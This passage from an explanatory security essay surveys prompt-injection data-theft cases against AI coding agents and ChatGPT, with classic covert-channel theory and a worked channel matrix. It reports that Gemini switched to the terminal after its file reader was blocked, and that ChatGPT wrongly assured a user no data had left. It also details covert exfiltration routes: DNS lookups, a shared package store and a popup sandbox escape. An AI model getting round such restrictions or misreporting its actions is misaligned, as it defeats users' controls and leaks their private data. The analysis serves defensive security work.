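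Marzouk calls the remedy "Secure for AI", the idea that developers should consider how an AI component could abuse a product's features when they design it, in addition to making it secure by design and by default. For an editor, this means reviewing old features and asking what each would do with text chosen by an attacker. Much of the practical advice that accompanied the findings is more conventional: users should open only trusted projects, and developers should give tools fewer privileges, strengthen the model's instructions and run commands in a sandbox. A command sandbox would not stop a schema request, because the editor makes it from outside the sandbox.

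Later flaws support the claim that schemas were only one example. In December 2025, the security company Mindgard reported a leak through Kiro's registry for add-ons called Powers. According to AVID, a public database of AI vulnerabilities, an injected instruction could make the registry lookup contact an attacker's site and send it the contents of local files. This was another of the editor's own requests, and turning off schema downloads would not have prevented it.

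The argument also applies outside editors, as the image attacks on chat clients showed. OpenAI's command-line agent Codex had a related flaw, CVE-2025-61260. When it launched, it ran commands listed in a project's configuration file without the user's approval, even though someone else might have changed that file.

Marzouk extends the principle to GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs in response to events in a code repository, such as a new bug report. The security company Aikido had found that injected text could make agents in these jobs leak secrets or run code. This case is weaker support for the threat model because the agents misused privileged tools they had been given directly. It shows that connecting an agent to an existing system is risky, which most people in the field already accepted, but it doesn't show that the system's forgotten features caused the vulnerability.

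The makers of an application that reacts to what an agent writes may be unable to list all its reactions. Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code team member blames user trust decisions in repo based attacks* (2026) quotes a developer known as Tyriar, who was answering a request for a specific warning about files that define automatic tasks. Tyriar said the team planned to change the default for tasks, but that trusting a folder also enables other things, which the core of VS Code could not determine "as extensions could do all sorts of things". Marzouk's threat model therefore has to cover the editor as each developer has set it up, including extensions that neither the editor's maker nor the agent's maker has examined.

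Developers can still make individual features safer once someone has noticed them. When Claude sends a file to a user in VS Code, the file's name normally appears as a link. If the file's path points to another computer on a network, Claude Code shows the path as plain text instead. Anthropic explains that opening such a path would contact that computer and, on Windows, could send it the user's login credentials.

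## Shells and code sandboxes that duplicate a disabled feature

The schema request came from the editor around the agent, but a disabled feature can also return through the agent's own tools. In Takashita's inventory, the command shell could still cause half of the listed effects after the tools named for them were removed. A code interpreter, which runs programs the agent writes, can also replace other tools if its environment allows it.

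A narrow tool, such as a file reader, makes a common request simple for the model and lets the product's maker attach a rule or a permission prompt to it. The same rule may not apply when the model opens the file through the shell.

### The Antigravity file restriction

To avoid accidentally publishing a project's passwords and access keys, developers often add the file that holds them to .gitignore, a list of files for Git to leave out of the project's history. Antigravity, Google's code editor, has a setting that lets its agent read files on this list, which is off by default.

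*Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, a November 2025 report by the security company PromptArmor, describes how the agent read such a file anyway. The user asked Gemini, the model behind the agent, for help connecting an application to an Oracle business service and linked to a guide found online. The guide contained instructions, in one-point type too small for a person to notice, to collect code and credentials and submit them to a tool that did not exist.

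Gemini tried to open the credentials file with its built-in file reader, but an Antigravity setting blocked it. The setting did not cover the terminal, so Gemini printed the file's contents there. It then added the credentials to a web address and had a browser subagent open that address. The browser's allowlist did not block the request because Google's default list included a public service where anyone can create an address and read the requests sent to it.

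PromptArmor says Gemini decided on its own to use the terminal. If so, an attacker does not need to know which of an agent's tools overlap, because the model will look for a substitute when one tool fails. It might do the same with no attacker involved, for instance while investigating why a program could not log in to a database.

A watchful user could have interrupted the attack. But the settings Google recommended during installation let Gemini decide when to ask for a review of its plans and commands, and Antigravity encourages people to run several agents in the background. Turning off the browser would have stopped this version of the attack, but PromptArmor says it found three more ways to get data out without the browser.

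Google warned users about the risk of data theft when they first opened Antigravity. PromptArmor took the warning as a sign that Google already knew of the problem, and published without reporting it privately first. The warning is a poor substitute for a working restriction. Users who see that the agent's access to ignored files is off have good reason to think the agent cannot read them, and they cannot learn from a general notice about leaks that the setting applies to only one tool.

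Google later added a sandbox for Antigravity's terminal. It was initially off by default and worked only on macOS, according to Google's documentation as quoted by the blogger DeepakNess. *Sandboxed terminal looses ability to use venv/node_modules (or anything in .gitignore)*, a user's post on Google's developer forum, reports that the sandbox stopped terminal commands from using anything on the .gitignore list. Developers list installed packages there as well as passwords, because packages are bulky and easy to download again, so the user could no longer run the project's own copy of Python. The sandbox blocked these files even though the user had given the agent access to ignored files. One workaround was to disable the list between saves to Git, which also removes whatever protection it gave the passwords. This is a single complaint, but it points to a difficulty with reusing a list that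 developers wrote for another purpose.

### What a deny rule covers

Claude Code users can write a rule that denies reading a particular file. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the rule applies to Claude's built-in file tools and to the common shell commands that Claude Code recognises as opening a file, so it would probably have blocked the step that Gemini took in Antigravity. It does not apply to a command that searches a whole folder without naming the file, or to a script that opens the file itself. Coding agents routinely write short scripts, so the rule is better at preventing casual reading than at stopping an agent that keeps trying.

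Rules that deny a shell command are similarly limited because they compare the command's text with a pattern, and an agent can often start the same program with a command that the pattern does not match. Anthropic says that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program".

For a firmer limit, Claude Code offers a sandbox in which the operating system controls which files and network domains shell commands can reach. These limits apply however a command is worded, and to any program it starts. But Anthropic explains that Claude's file and web tools run outside the sandbox, so it doesn't stop the built-in file reader from opening a folder closed to sandboxed commands, or limit the web-fetching tool to its list of permitted domains. A user can restrict both shell commands and the built-in tools by writing a deny rule and turning the sandbox on, because Claude Code includes its deny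 rules when it configures the sandbox.

| Route to a private file in Claude Code | Deny rule, sandbox off | Sandbox read limit only | Deny rule, sandbox on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in file reader | blocked | open | blocked |
| Recognised shell command that names the file | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| Script that opens the file | open | blocked | blocked |
| Local MCP server that can read files | open | open | open |

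The route in the last row stays open because MCP servers on the user's computer run outside the sandbox with the user's full access. Anthropic suggests running all of Claude Code inside a container or a virtual machine so that the same boundary contains these servers too.

The sandbox columns also apply only if every command stays inside the sandbox. The sandbox is off by default and does not run directly on Windows. If it cannot start, Claude Code normally runs commands without it. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again outside. In Manual mode the user has to approve this, unless they have already written a rule allowing the command. Users can turn off both fallbacks.

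Other vendors describe a similar overlap. Cursor's *Ignore files* says that users can hide files from the agent, but that terminal commands and MCP tools may still be able to read them. In the forum thread *cursorignore blocks file read and bash commands, but not the Grep tool*, a user of a February 2026 version reported that the ignore list blocked the file reader and, less consistently, the terminal, but that the agent's search tool could still read the hidden files' contents. The documentation for OpenClaw, another agent, explains in *Sandbox vs Tool Policy vs Elevated* that the tool policy works by tool name, so denying the tools that write files does not make the shell read-only. The Zed editor's *Sandboxing* calls permissions for individual tools "of limited use" once an agent tries to run a complicated script, and Zed also relies on the operating system for enforcement.

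These warnings are explicit but easy to miss, because the switch is in a settings panel or a project file and its limits are explained on a separate page. The Cursor thread also suggests that documentation can be out of date, so a careful user would test a restriction by asking the agent to read a harmless file with each of its tools.

### What a code sandbox isolates

Chat products such as ChatGPT usually run code on the vendor's servers, inside a container. A container gives a program its own files and its own view of what else is running, and the vendor can restrict its network connections. Running code in a restricted container is a more promising way to deal with overlapping tools. The code interpreter can still attempt anything, including fetching a web page after the user has turned off browsing, but the container's restrictions should block the attempt.

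No useful container is fully closed, however. It has to receive the user's files and return results, and it relies on services that the vendor runs for many containers at once. It also separates only the parties its designers chose to separate. In Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, Rehberger showed that each user had a separate container, but that every custom GPT that person used ran in the same container. (A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that someone has set up with particular instructions, files and connections, and may have published for others.) One GPT could therefore read or overwrite files the user had given to another. OpenAI fixed this in May 2024.

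### How a name lookup leaves a closed network

The domain name system (DNS) translates host names, such as example.com, into the numerical addresses of servers. To look up an address, a program sends the name to a resolver, a server that usually belongs to the program's own network or that network's provider. If the resolver has no stored answer, it queries other servers until it reaches one that holds the domain's records. The domain's owner chooses that last server and can make it record every name it receives.

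The owner of a domain can also use any number of names beneath it. A program can therefore add a short piece of private text to the front of an attacker's domain and look up the address of the resulting name. The attacker's server receives the text even if it replies that it has no such record. Longer data takes more lookups, and the replies can carry a little data back.

DNS lookups often keep working on networks that block web traffic, because the program making the lookup contacts only the local resolver. The network allows this because programs also need the resolver to find internal services. The resolver then contacts outside servers on the program's behalf, much as the Teams preview service did in EchoLeak, so a firewall that checks only for outside connections from the container itself does not block the lookup.

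### Check Point's finding in March 2026

OpenAI said the container in which ChatGPT analyses data could not make direct requests to the internet. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (30 March 2026) confirms that ordinary connections from the container failed, but domain name lookups still worked. The researchers used these lookups to send data from a conversation to a server they controlled.

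The attack began with a malicious prompt. A victim might copy one from a website that advertised it as a productivity trick or a way to unlock paid features, so a strange-looking block of text would arouse little suspicion. An attacker could also put the instructions in a custom GPT, so the victim had nothing to paste. After that, every new message could leak. The attacker could ask for the victim's own words, text from uploaded files or ChatGPT's conclusions about them. The conclusions may be the most attractive target, because a short summary is easier to send through a narrow channel than a long document and often contains what the attacker wanted from it.

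In one demonstration, the researchers built a GPT that acted as a personal doctor. The user uploaded lab results that included the patient's name, then described symptoms. The GPT gave a medical assessment as usual, while the researchers' server received the patient's identity and the assessment.

Nothing on the screen suggested that data had left. When a custom GPT sends information to an outside service through an Action, the official mechanism for this, ChatGPT shows the user the destination and the data and asks for approval. That prompt was part of Actions, and according to Check Point's *When AI Trust Breaks*, ChatGPT did not classify lookups as sharing data with outsiders. A user who knew about the prompt could therefore reasonably, but wrongly, take its absence to mean that no data was going out.

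In the demonstration, when the user asked whether the uploaded data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT confidently answered that it had not and that the file was only in a secure internal location. Check Point Research believes the model assumed the container could not send data out, which would also explain why it did not resist the instructions. This explanation is likely, but it is inferred from the model's behaviour. The model could not observe traffic between the resolver and the outside, so its denial was not evidence about where the data had gone.

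Because replies could carry data back, the researchers could also send commands into the container and receive the results, which gave them a remote shell. These commands did not pass through the conversation, so the safety checks on ChatGPT's replies did not apply to them.

Check Point calls the assumptions of the platform, the model and the users all "reasonable". The users' assumptions were reasonable, but the platform's are harder to defend, because network administrators have known for more than two decades that DNS lookups can carry hidden data. OpenAI told the researchers that it had already found the underlying problem, and it finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026, more than five weeks before the disclosure. Check Point does not explain what OpenAI changed. Zenity Labs' *It's Always DNS in Claude’s Sandbox* describes a similar oversight at Anthropic, where a sandbox blocked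 web requests but still allowed DNS lookups.

### A channel between accounts

On 8 September 2026, Alexey Bukhteyev of Check Point Research published *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*, about a channel in ChatGPT that did not need the internet. Programs often depend on packages of code written by other people, which a developer would normally download. OpenAI supplied packages from an internal store, which ran on a product called Artifactory, so that its containers would not need an internet connection. Containers belonging to different accounts could not contact one another, but they could all reach the store.

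Besides handing out packages, the store let a container attach text or other data to an item as a property, a kind of label, according to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*. A container from one account could read a label that another account's container had written moments before. The sender could split data too large for one label across several.

An attacker first had to get an instruction into the victim's session. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) lists three ways: a prompt the victim pastes, a shared conversation the victim opens and continues, or a custom GPT. The victim then sent one ordinary message. In the same turn as its answer, ChatGPT checked the store for the attacker's commands, carried them out and left the result there for the attacker's own ChatGPT session to collect. In the demonstration,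 the result was email from the victim's connected Gmail account.

Blocking every connection and lookup from the containers to the internet would not have stopped this transfer, because the separation between accounts failed and the data could reach the wrong person without leaving OpenAI's systems. A container needs to read from the store to install a package, but it doesn't need to write labels there. Making the store read-only for containers would therefore probably have closed the channel while still letting them install packages. OpenAI confirmed that it had shut down the Artifactory installation involved, and the channel had stopped working by the time Check Point completed its report.

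eSecurity Planet advises users to disconnect apps they do not need and to choose the "Always ask" setting, which makes ChatGPT request approval before a connected app acts. Both measures limit what a hijacked session can collect, and a prompt about Gmail might have made the victim suspicious. Neither would have closed the channel, since the package store was not a connected app and users had no switch for it.

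## What ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode restricts and how it was bypassed

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode turns off many features with one switch. OpenAI built it to stop injected instructions from making ChatGPT send out a user's data, and published a list of what it restricts. Researchers later found a way around it. Lockdown Mode is therefore the fullest public test so far of whether turning off the right features can contain an agent.

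OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the mode on 13 February 2026, a week before the company finished closing the name-lookup channel in ChatGPT's code container. OpenAI first offered it in the versions of ChatGPT for large companies, universities, healthcare and teachers, where administrators give it to people through a special role. On 4 June OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts, including free ones, and to business accounts that customers set up themselves. In the announcement, OpenAI recommends the mode for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and says most other people do not need it.

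### What the mode turns off

Lockdown Mode works on the last step of a theft, the outgoing request that carries data to an attacker. OpenAI's current help page describes these effects:

| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | ChatGPT reads only cached pages |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show them in ordinary replies or fetch them from the web |
| Deep research (long investigations of the web) | Off |
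| Agent mode (ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites) | Off |
| Canvas networking | Users cannot approve network access for code that ChatGPT writes in Canvas, its editing panel |
| File downloads | ChatGPT cannot download files to analyse |
| Memory, file uploads, conversation sharing, use of chats to improve models | No change |
| Network access in Codex | No change |

With cached browsing, ChatGPT reads a copy of the page that OpenAI already holds, so the request stays inside OpenAI's network and the attacker's server can't log it. The drawback is that search results may be stale or missing.

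OpenAI calls the mode "deterministic", meaning that ordinary software applies the same rule every time, regardless of what the model outputs. According to the announcement, OpenAI disables some features entirely because it cannot give "strong deterministic guarantees of data safety" for them. The Canvas restriction also stops users from approving connections, which they could otherwise do without noticing where the connections led. This is sensible because confirmation prompts have worked poorly elsewhere.

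### What it leaves alone

Memory and uploaded files can both bring private data into a conversation, and an uploaded file can also contain an injection. Leaving them on fits the mode's purpose, since it is meant to remove only the outside communication from Willison's trifecta. Conversation sharing sends text out, but the user has to start it.

ChatGPT can also still analyse files the user uploads, which normally means running code in its container. The mode therefore relies on the container's isolation, which failed in both of Check Point's earlier findings.

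The exclusion of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is more likely to surprise people. Codex has its own network access setting, with a list of permitted domains and a choice of request types. OpenAI labels this setting "Elevated Risk" and explains the dangers. A separate setting is reasonable because programmers often want the agent to look up documentation. But a coding agent reads strangers' code alongside private files, and someone who has just turned on Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT could easily assume that it covers Codex too.

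On a personal account, the user can also turn the mode off for a single chat from a label in the message box. This makes the mode easier to live with, but a user who gets tired of missing images and old search results can remove the protection from that chat.

OpenAI did anticipate at least one dangerous combination of settings. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* reported in June that enabling Lockdown Mode disabled Developer Mode, a setting for people who build and test their own connections to ChatGPT, and vice versa.

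### How OpenAI grades connected apps

Apps connect ChatGPT to services such as email, calendars and file stores, and Lockdown Mode's restrictions on them depend on the type of account. On personal accounts and self-managed business accounts, it blocks live access to outside services and any write actions that conflict with its protections. Help Net Security reported that when the mode reached these accounts in June, it still allowed connectors that used synced data, which OpenAI had already copied to its own systems.

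Some important work depends on apps, so Lockdown Mode does not automatically disable all of them in a workspace that an organisation manages. Administrators choose which apps are available, and which actions within each app. Employees of different companies can therefore face very different risks even with Lockdown Mode on.

To help administrators choose, OpenAI grades apps and actions by how easily data could leak through them. Every action in an untrusted app is high risk, even a read. A read sends a query to whoever runs the app, who may be the attacker. In a trusted app, a write is high risk if many people might see the result or if the administrator cannot tell who will. The risk is medium if only trusted people can see it.

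The page also rates reading from a trusted app as medium risk. OpenAI considers reading safer than writing because it changes nothing that an outsider could observe, but it can still supply the private data an attacker wants. Searches of an index that the administrator manages, which can avoid a live request to the outside service, are also rated medium risk. The page rates no app or action as low risk.

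Unlike the main list, which names features, this grading is based on what an action changes and who can see the change. An administrator can therefore apply it to an app that did not exist when OpenAI wrote the page. Applying it is close to working out what belongs to the agent's effective action space.

Administrators have to work out for themselves who can see an effect, which may require tracing it through several steps. An administrator would probably have classified Copilot Cowork's emails to the user's own inbox as writes with limited visibility, even though the emails could trigger image requests. OpenAI advises caution with such writes, but its page doesn't explain how to trace their effects beyond the first step.

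### The HTML preview bypass

ChatGPT usually puts the code it writes in a code block. In February 2026, the month OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT became able to display a block of HTML as a working web page inside the chat. Such a page can contain scripts that the browser runs, and an attacker who controls the prompt can influence what those scripts do.

OpenAI therefore ran the preview in a sandbox. The browser provides this sandbox, which is separate from the container on OpenAI's servers. A web page can display another page in a frame, and the browser can restrict what the framed page is able to do. Duggan (2026), in *Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup*, explains that OpenAI placed the preview inside two nested frames and intercepted its requests for outside resources. OpenAI's *Working with writing blocks and code blocks in ChatGPT* adds that ChatGPT may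 ask for permission before a preview connects to outside resources.

The bypass used popup windows, which the sandbox's permissions allowed the preview to open and run outside the sandbox. To control these popups, OpenAI relied on a script that replaced the browser's function for opening windows with a version that asked the user first. Alexey Bukhteyev, who also found the package-store channel between ChatGPT accounts, discovered that code in the preview could still access the original function. Anything in a popup opened that way was outside both the sandbox and Lockdown Mode's restrictions.

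Check Point disclosed the flaw on 5 November 2026. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that an attack could begin with a malicious prompt, a malicious custom GPT or a shared chat. Lockdown Mode deliberately leaves conversation sharing on, and custom GPTs do not appear on its published list.

How much the victim had to do depended on the host application. ChatGPT Classic, a desktop app built on Electron (a framework that packages web pages as desktop programs), opened the popup without a click. In Check Point's demonstration, a malicious custom GPT silently sent chat messages to the researchers' server while the user talked to it. In a web browser, the victim first had to click inside the preview because browsers normally block unrequested popups, according to *ChatGPT Locked the Doors and Left a Window Open*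 (Brinsa, 2026).

A single click is a modest obstacle, since people expect to click on things in a web page. But it still made the same preview more dangerous in one host application than in another, and OpenAI's list of restricted features doesn't distinguish between the two applications.

The desktop app, however, gave more protection against malware than the browser did. It did not download files automatically, so the victim had to click a link, whereas the browser allowed an automatic download after the first click. The popup kept ChatGPT's icon and showed a title chosen by the attacker, which made a fake update look convincing. The researchers could also sign the user out of the desktop app, and an attacker could then show a fake login page. These problems are serious, but OpenAI designed Lockdown Mode to reduce data theft through prompt injection, so only the theft of chat messages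 counts as a failure of the mode itself.

On 18 September OpenAI told Check Point that it had removed both popup permissions from the outer frame, and Check Point confirmed that its technique no longer worked. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that OpenAI made the change on its own servers, so users did not have to install anything. Duggan found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Check Point does not say when OpenAI set the permissions, but if they were there when the preview appeared, the flaw lasted about seven months.

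### Another flaw in the same component

The preview failed again within weeks. In October 2026, researchers at Parameter Labs found that an attacker could publish a ChatGPT conversation through the normal sharing feature and take over the account of any signed-in user who opened the link. Goyal (2026) reports in *Do the Math* that the team's code listed the victim's conversations, read a private one and sent its contents to an outside server. In one version the victim also had to click the Preview button, but in another the preview opened automatically.

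The shared conversation contained an interactive graph and an HTML preview. To draw the graph, ChatGPT loaded a mathematics library that also listened for messages from other parts of the page. The preview was sandboxed and could not read the main page, but browsers allow a framed page to send messages out. The library did not check who had sent a message, so the preview could make it insert the attacker's content into the main page. ChatGPT's content security policy should have stopped the attacker's script, but it permitted scripts from YouTube, and a YouTube service would return text that the attacker had supplied. As with the Teams and Bing relays, a permitted host did something that whoever wrote the policy had probably not considered.

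OpenAI rated the report P1 for severity and fixed the flaw on 26 October. It paid a $5,000 bounty, which Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, considered a bit low for something so serious.

Check Point told The Hacker News that the two flaws were different but in the same component. The flaw Check Point found let content escape from the preview into a separate window, while Parameter Labs got code running in the main ChatGPT page, where the code could act as the victim, so removing the popup permissions did not prevent the takeover.

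Goyal presents the flaw as an account takeover, not a bypass of Lockdown Mode, so it is weaker evidence about the mode than Check Point's work. But it shows how hard it is to judge features one at a time, because the attack needed both the graph and the preview, which looked harmless separately.

### What the switches still achieve

Lockdown Mode is still useful. Willison (2026) welcomed it in June, partly because it doesn't rely on an AI system to decide what is safe. Careful wording got the EchoLeak email past Microsoft's classifier, but it cannot get around a rule that blocks all live browsing.

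Willison also concluded that ChatGPT in its default settings does not robustly protect against a determined attempt to steal data. OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, described Lockdown Mode as an excellent tool for people at elevated risk, for whom the loss of features was worthwhile.

Disabling features also changes what an attacker needs. When a product loads outside images by design, an attacker can use that feature without finding a bug, and the vendor can stop this only by giving up some functionality. Check Point, by contrast, had to find a defect, which OpenAI could repair while keeping the preview. Turning a feature off also protects the user from any undiscovered bugs in it.

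The path-cutting test ignores this advantage because it treats one open path the same as ten. That is the right way to decide whether a theft is possible, but it does not measure how hard the remaining path is to find. An attacker who must discover an unknown flaw in a browser sandbox has a harder task than one who can read about a suitable feature on a help page. This is a good reason to turn the mode on for someone who handles sensitive data and can manage without live browsing.

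Lockdown Mode does not make it safe to put every kind of information into the chat. OpenAI warns on its help page that the mode "does not guarantee data exfiltration cannot happen" and that risk may remain through enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of capabilities and newly discovered techniques. The warning has proved accurate, since Check Point's popup was a newly discovered technique and the graph and the preview were an unforeseen combination. Duggan advises organisations to record the mode as a risk reduction.

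The word "deterministic" could still mislead a reader who skips the warning. The rule that limits browsing to cached pages may work the same way every time, but that gives no assurance about paths that no rule covers.

It is unclear how much the mode reduces the risk in practice. There are no public figures on how many attacks it has stopped, and Duggan notes that it is not known how many users had it on while the popup flaw existed.

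### The missing entry and the faulty sandbox

Brinsa emphasises that HTML previews were not on the published list of restrictions. They are still not on it. From the details, the explanation seems more complicated than OpenAI forgetting a feature and the data escaping through it.

The list does include Canvas networking, and Willison thinks HTML previews are the latest version of what OpenAI used to call Canvas. A report on Check Point's findings by the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr includes a picture of a Lockdown Mode warning that appears when something tries to reach an outside resource. The mode therefore probably did restrict the preview's ordinary requests. If so, adding "HTML previews" to the list would have made no difference, because the preview's restrictions did not apply to the popup.

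To that extent the bypass was an ordinary implementation bug. OpenAI gave the sandbox looser permissions than it wanted to and tried to compensate with a script that missed some cases. Web developers make similar mistakes in products that contain no AI. Eli Smadja, Check Point's head of research, concluded that AI security controls "are only as strong as the wider application environment around them". That is true of almost any security control, including a mode that used some other method.

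The bypass exposes a weakness in how OpenAI chose what to disable. If Lockdown Mode had turned previews off completely, as it does with deep research, Check Point's attack would have failed despite the bug. OpenAI said it disabled some features entirely because it could not give strong guarantees for them. The preview ran next to the conversation, executed code that an attacker could influence, and relied on a fairly intricate arrangement of frames and scripts for safety. The published accounts don't show whether OpenAI judged that arrangement strong enough or never applied its standard to it.

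A preview is easy to overlook because it seems to only display code, whereas browsing and agent mode obviously connect to the web. The chat clients that loaded images from a model's reply had the same problem. Like those image requests, the popup's request came from the user's own computer, so controls on OpenAI's servers could not stop it.

A list of named features is also hard for users to check as the product changes. Code blocks can now preview React components (pieces of an interactive page), SVG images, diagrams and charts as well as HTML pages. OpenAI's help page for code blocks does not mention Lockdown Mode, and its Lockdown Mode page does not mention previews, so a user who reads both cannot tell which previews the mode restricts or how.

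OpenAI's method of grading apps would have handled a new feature better, because someone could have asked on the first day of the preview what the feature might cause and whether an attacker could see the result. Even then, the approval script would have made the popup path look closed, and only testing the script would have shown that the path was open.

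## How to list every channel an agent has

Lockdown Mode's published list names features, but the path-cutting test requires a list of channels, the paths by which an agent's output can change something another party can observe. Researchers worked on making such lists long before AI agents existed, because an operating system often runs programs for users who do not trust one another.

### The confinement problem

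*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program, the "service", on private data. The service could leak the data to its owner, usually without leaving any sign. The confinement problem is how to stop the service from passing information to any program except the one that called it. An agent under prompt injection is in much the same position as the service, with the attacker in place of the owner.

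Lampson listed ways for the service to leak data to its owner. If it has memory, it can store the data until its owner next calls it. It can write a permanent file in the owner's directory, or a temporary one that the owner reads before it disappears. It can send a message to one of the owner's programs, or encode a little information in the bill, since the owner has to receive a copy.

The service can also signal in two less obvious ways. Many systems prevent one program from writing to a file while another is reading it, so the service can open and close a file while the owner's program repeatedly tries to open it and records whether it succeeds. The service can also vary how heavily it uses the computer, and a program running at the same time can detect the change in speed.

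Lampson sorted these leaks into three kinds of channel:

- Storage channels use anything the operating system keeps that the service can write and an outside program can read, including the state of a file lock.
- Legitimate channels, such as the bill, have a proper purpose but can carry extra information.
- Covert channels, such as the load on the machine, were never intended to carry information.

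The leaks in AI products fit this scheme fairly well. An image's address resembles the bill, because the server must receive the address before it can return the image. The labels in OpenAI's package store were a storage channel. Later writers generally use "covert channel" more broadly, to include storage channels that nobody designed for communication.

### Why transitivity matters

The simplest way to confine a program that keeps no memory between calls is to forbid it to call any other program. Lampson named this rule total isolation and defined a "call" as any transfer of control that the confined program causes. He rejected the rule as impractical because a program needs the operating system for almost everything.

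The transitivity rule is more practical. If a confined program calls another program that the customer does not trust, the second program must be confined too. Trusting a program here means believing that it will not leak the data or help a confined program leak it.

A list of disabled features has no equivalent of Lampson's rule. It restricts what the agent can do directly, but the chat window, the editor and the name resolver also act on what the agent writes. Under the rule, each of them must be either confined or trustworthy, and in the disclosed attacks they were neither. For instance, VS Code's schema requests helped hijacked agents leak private files, although Microsoft did not intend this. The rule also applies to whatever those components call. In EchoLeak, a content security policy confined the browser, but not the Teams service that the browser was allowed to call.

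Some channels have to stay open. For these, Lampson proposed masking, in which the caller, not the confined program, determines everything that goes into the program's legitimate and covert channels. He admitted that letting customers determine their own bill seems absurd at first, but pointed out that purchase orders work this way. The vendor publishes its prices, the customer works out the total, and the vendor can refuse the job.

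Masking only works if the operating system forces the program's behaviour to match what the caller specified. For example, it can slow the program down or add unnecessary disk reads so that observers can't learn anything from the load on the machine.

Anthropic's current rule for web_fetch in the Claude chat assistant allows only addresses that come from the user or from a web search. This is close to masking, but Claude still chooses which search result to open.

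You have to find all the channels before you can block or mask them. Lampson thought their number was "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite", but he doubted that any rigorous method could identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

### The shared resource matrix

Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983) describes a more systematic way to search for channels, though it doesn't guarantee finding all of them. Before then, people had mostly looked for channels case by case or with tools tied to one specification language. Kemmerer's method also works on a plain English description, so a team can begin before it has written any code.

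The analyst first lists every resource that more than one process (a running program) can read or change, then splits each resource into attributes, because two processes may have access to different attributes of the same resource. For example, one might be able to read only whether a file is locked, and another only its size. The analyst then makes a table with the attributes as rows and the system's operations as columns.

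The analyst then writes R in a cell if the operation reads the attribute and M if the operation modifies it. In an English description, words such as "checks" and "if" usually indicate a read, and words such as "set" and "replace" usually indicate a modification. A condition counts as a read even when the operation copies nothing, because the result depends on the attribute's value.

Next, the analyst adds indirect reads. Suppose a login operation reads the password file and updates a list of active users, and a second operation reads only that list. The list may depend on the passwords, so the analyst adds an R for the password file to the second operation's column. In general, an operation that reads an attribute also gains all the reads of any operation that modifies that attribute. The analyst repeats this until no new marks appear. A computer can carry out this step, which traces the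 chains of programs that concerned Lampson.

Only rows that contain both an R and an M can be channels. For a storage channel, Kemmerer requires that:

1. the sender and the receiver have access to the same attribute;
2. the sender can make it change;
3. the receiver can detect the change;
4. something starts the exchange and keeps its steps in order.

A timing channel has the same first and last requirements, but the middle two differ. Both parties need a time reference, such as a clock, and the sender must be able to affect how long the receiver takes to detect a change. For example, one process might vary how long it holds a shared processor while another measures its own wait.

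The table helps with the first three requirements for a storage channel, but the fourth takes what Kemmerer calls "imagination and insight". The analyst has to think of a sequence of events that would make the channel work, then give each read one of four verdicts: the two parties already have a legal way to communicate, the receiver learns nothing useful, the sender and receiver are the same process, or the read is a potential channel.

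Kemmerer demonstrated the method on a small file system in which a process must lock a file before writing to it, and cannot lock it while another process has it open for reading. A process that may only read can therefore send a 1 by opening the file or a 0 by leaving it closed. A process that may only write receives the bit by trying to lock the file. The access rules forbid passing information in this direction, and neither process changes the file's contents.

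The line between storage and timing channels is less clear than the two sets of requirements suggest. In an example from *Lecture 21* (2026) of a UC Davis computer security course, two virtual machines share a disk. The sender leaves the disk's arm in one of two positions, which determines the order in which the receiver's next two requests come back. The lecture treats the order of events as a kind of clock and classes this as a timing channel. Timing the requests would reveal the same bit, but this also looks like a storage channel because the receiver needs no clock.

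### A worked matrix for a coding assistant

This example uses the imaginary coding agent that still had two open paths after its user turned browsing off. Here the agent can also run code in a container that blocks web traffic but still looks up domain names, as ChatGPT's did until February 2026. A defender wants to know whether private text the agent has read can reach an outsider who runs a web server and the name server for a domain. Apart from browsing, the matrix includes only image loading, schema fetching and name lookups, three channels that vendors have already fixed or documented.

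| Attribute | Agent fetches page | Agent writes reply | Agent writes file | Agent runs code | Chat window shows reply | Editor opens JSON file | Resolver forwards lookup | Outsider reads logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private text | R | R | R | R | r | r | r | r |
| Reply | | M | | | R | | | r |
| JSON file | | | M | | | R | | r |
| Name to look up | | | | M | | | R | r |
| Web server's log | M | | | | M | M | | R |
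| Name server's log | | | | | | | M | R |

A small r marks an indirect read. For example, the chat window reads the reply, which the agent may have written using private text, so the chat window gets an r in the first row. When the window loads an image, it adds an entry to the web server's log, which the outsider reads. The outsider's column therefore gets an r for both the reply and the private text. A web request and the name lookup before it count as one event, which keeps the matrix small.

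The two logs are the attributes the outsider can see directly, and both meet the requirements for a storage channel. The agent can change each log through other software, and the outsider can detect the change. An injected instruction starts the exchange, and the log keeps the entries in order.

Turning browsing off deletes the first column of marks, which changes two of the six rows. The private text now has three direct reads instead of four, and the web server's log has two modifications instead of three. The outsider's column stays the same even after the defender works out the indirect reads again, because the chat window, the editor and the resolver still supply all of those reads.

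Turning browsing off does change some of the verdicts, however. While the agent may browse to any address, it has a legal way to send requests to the outsider's server. Under Kemmerer's first verdict, the defender could then dismiss the image and schema requests, since they give an attacker nothing that browsing does not. Once browsing is off, that legal channel is gone and the same requests become potential covert channels. An audit made with browsing on would have marked as harmless the entries that matter most when it is off. The defender therefore has to analyse the matrix again after changing a setting, even if the software is the same.

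The matrix also makes it easy to see what further restrictions would achieve:

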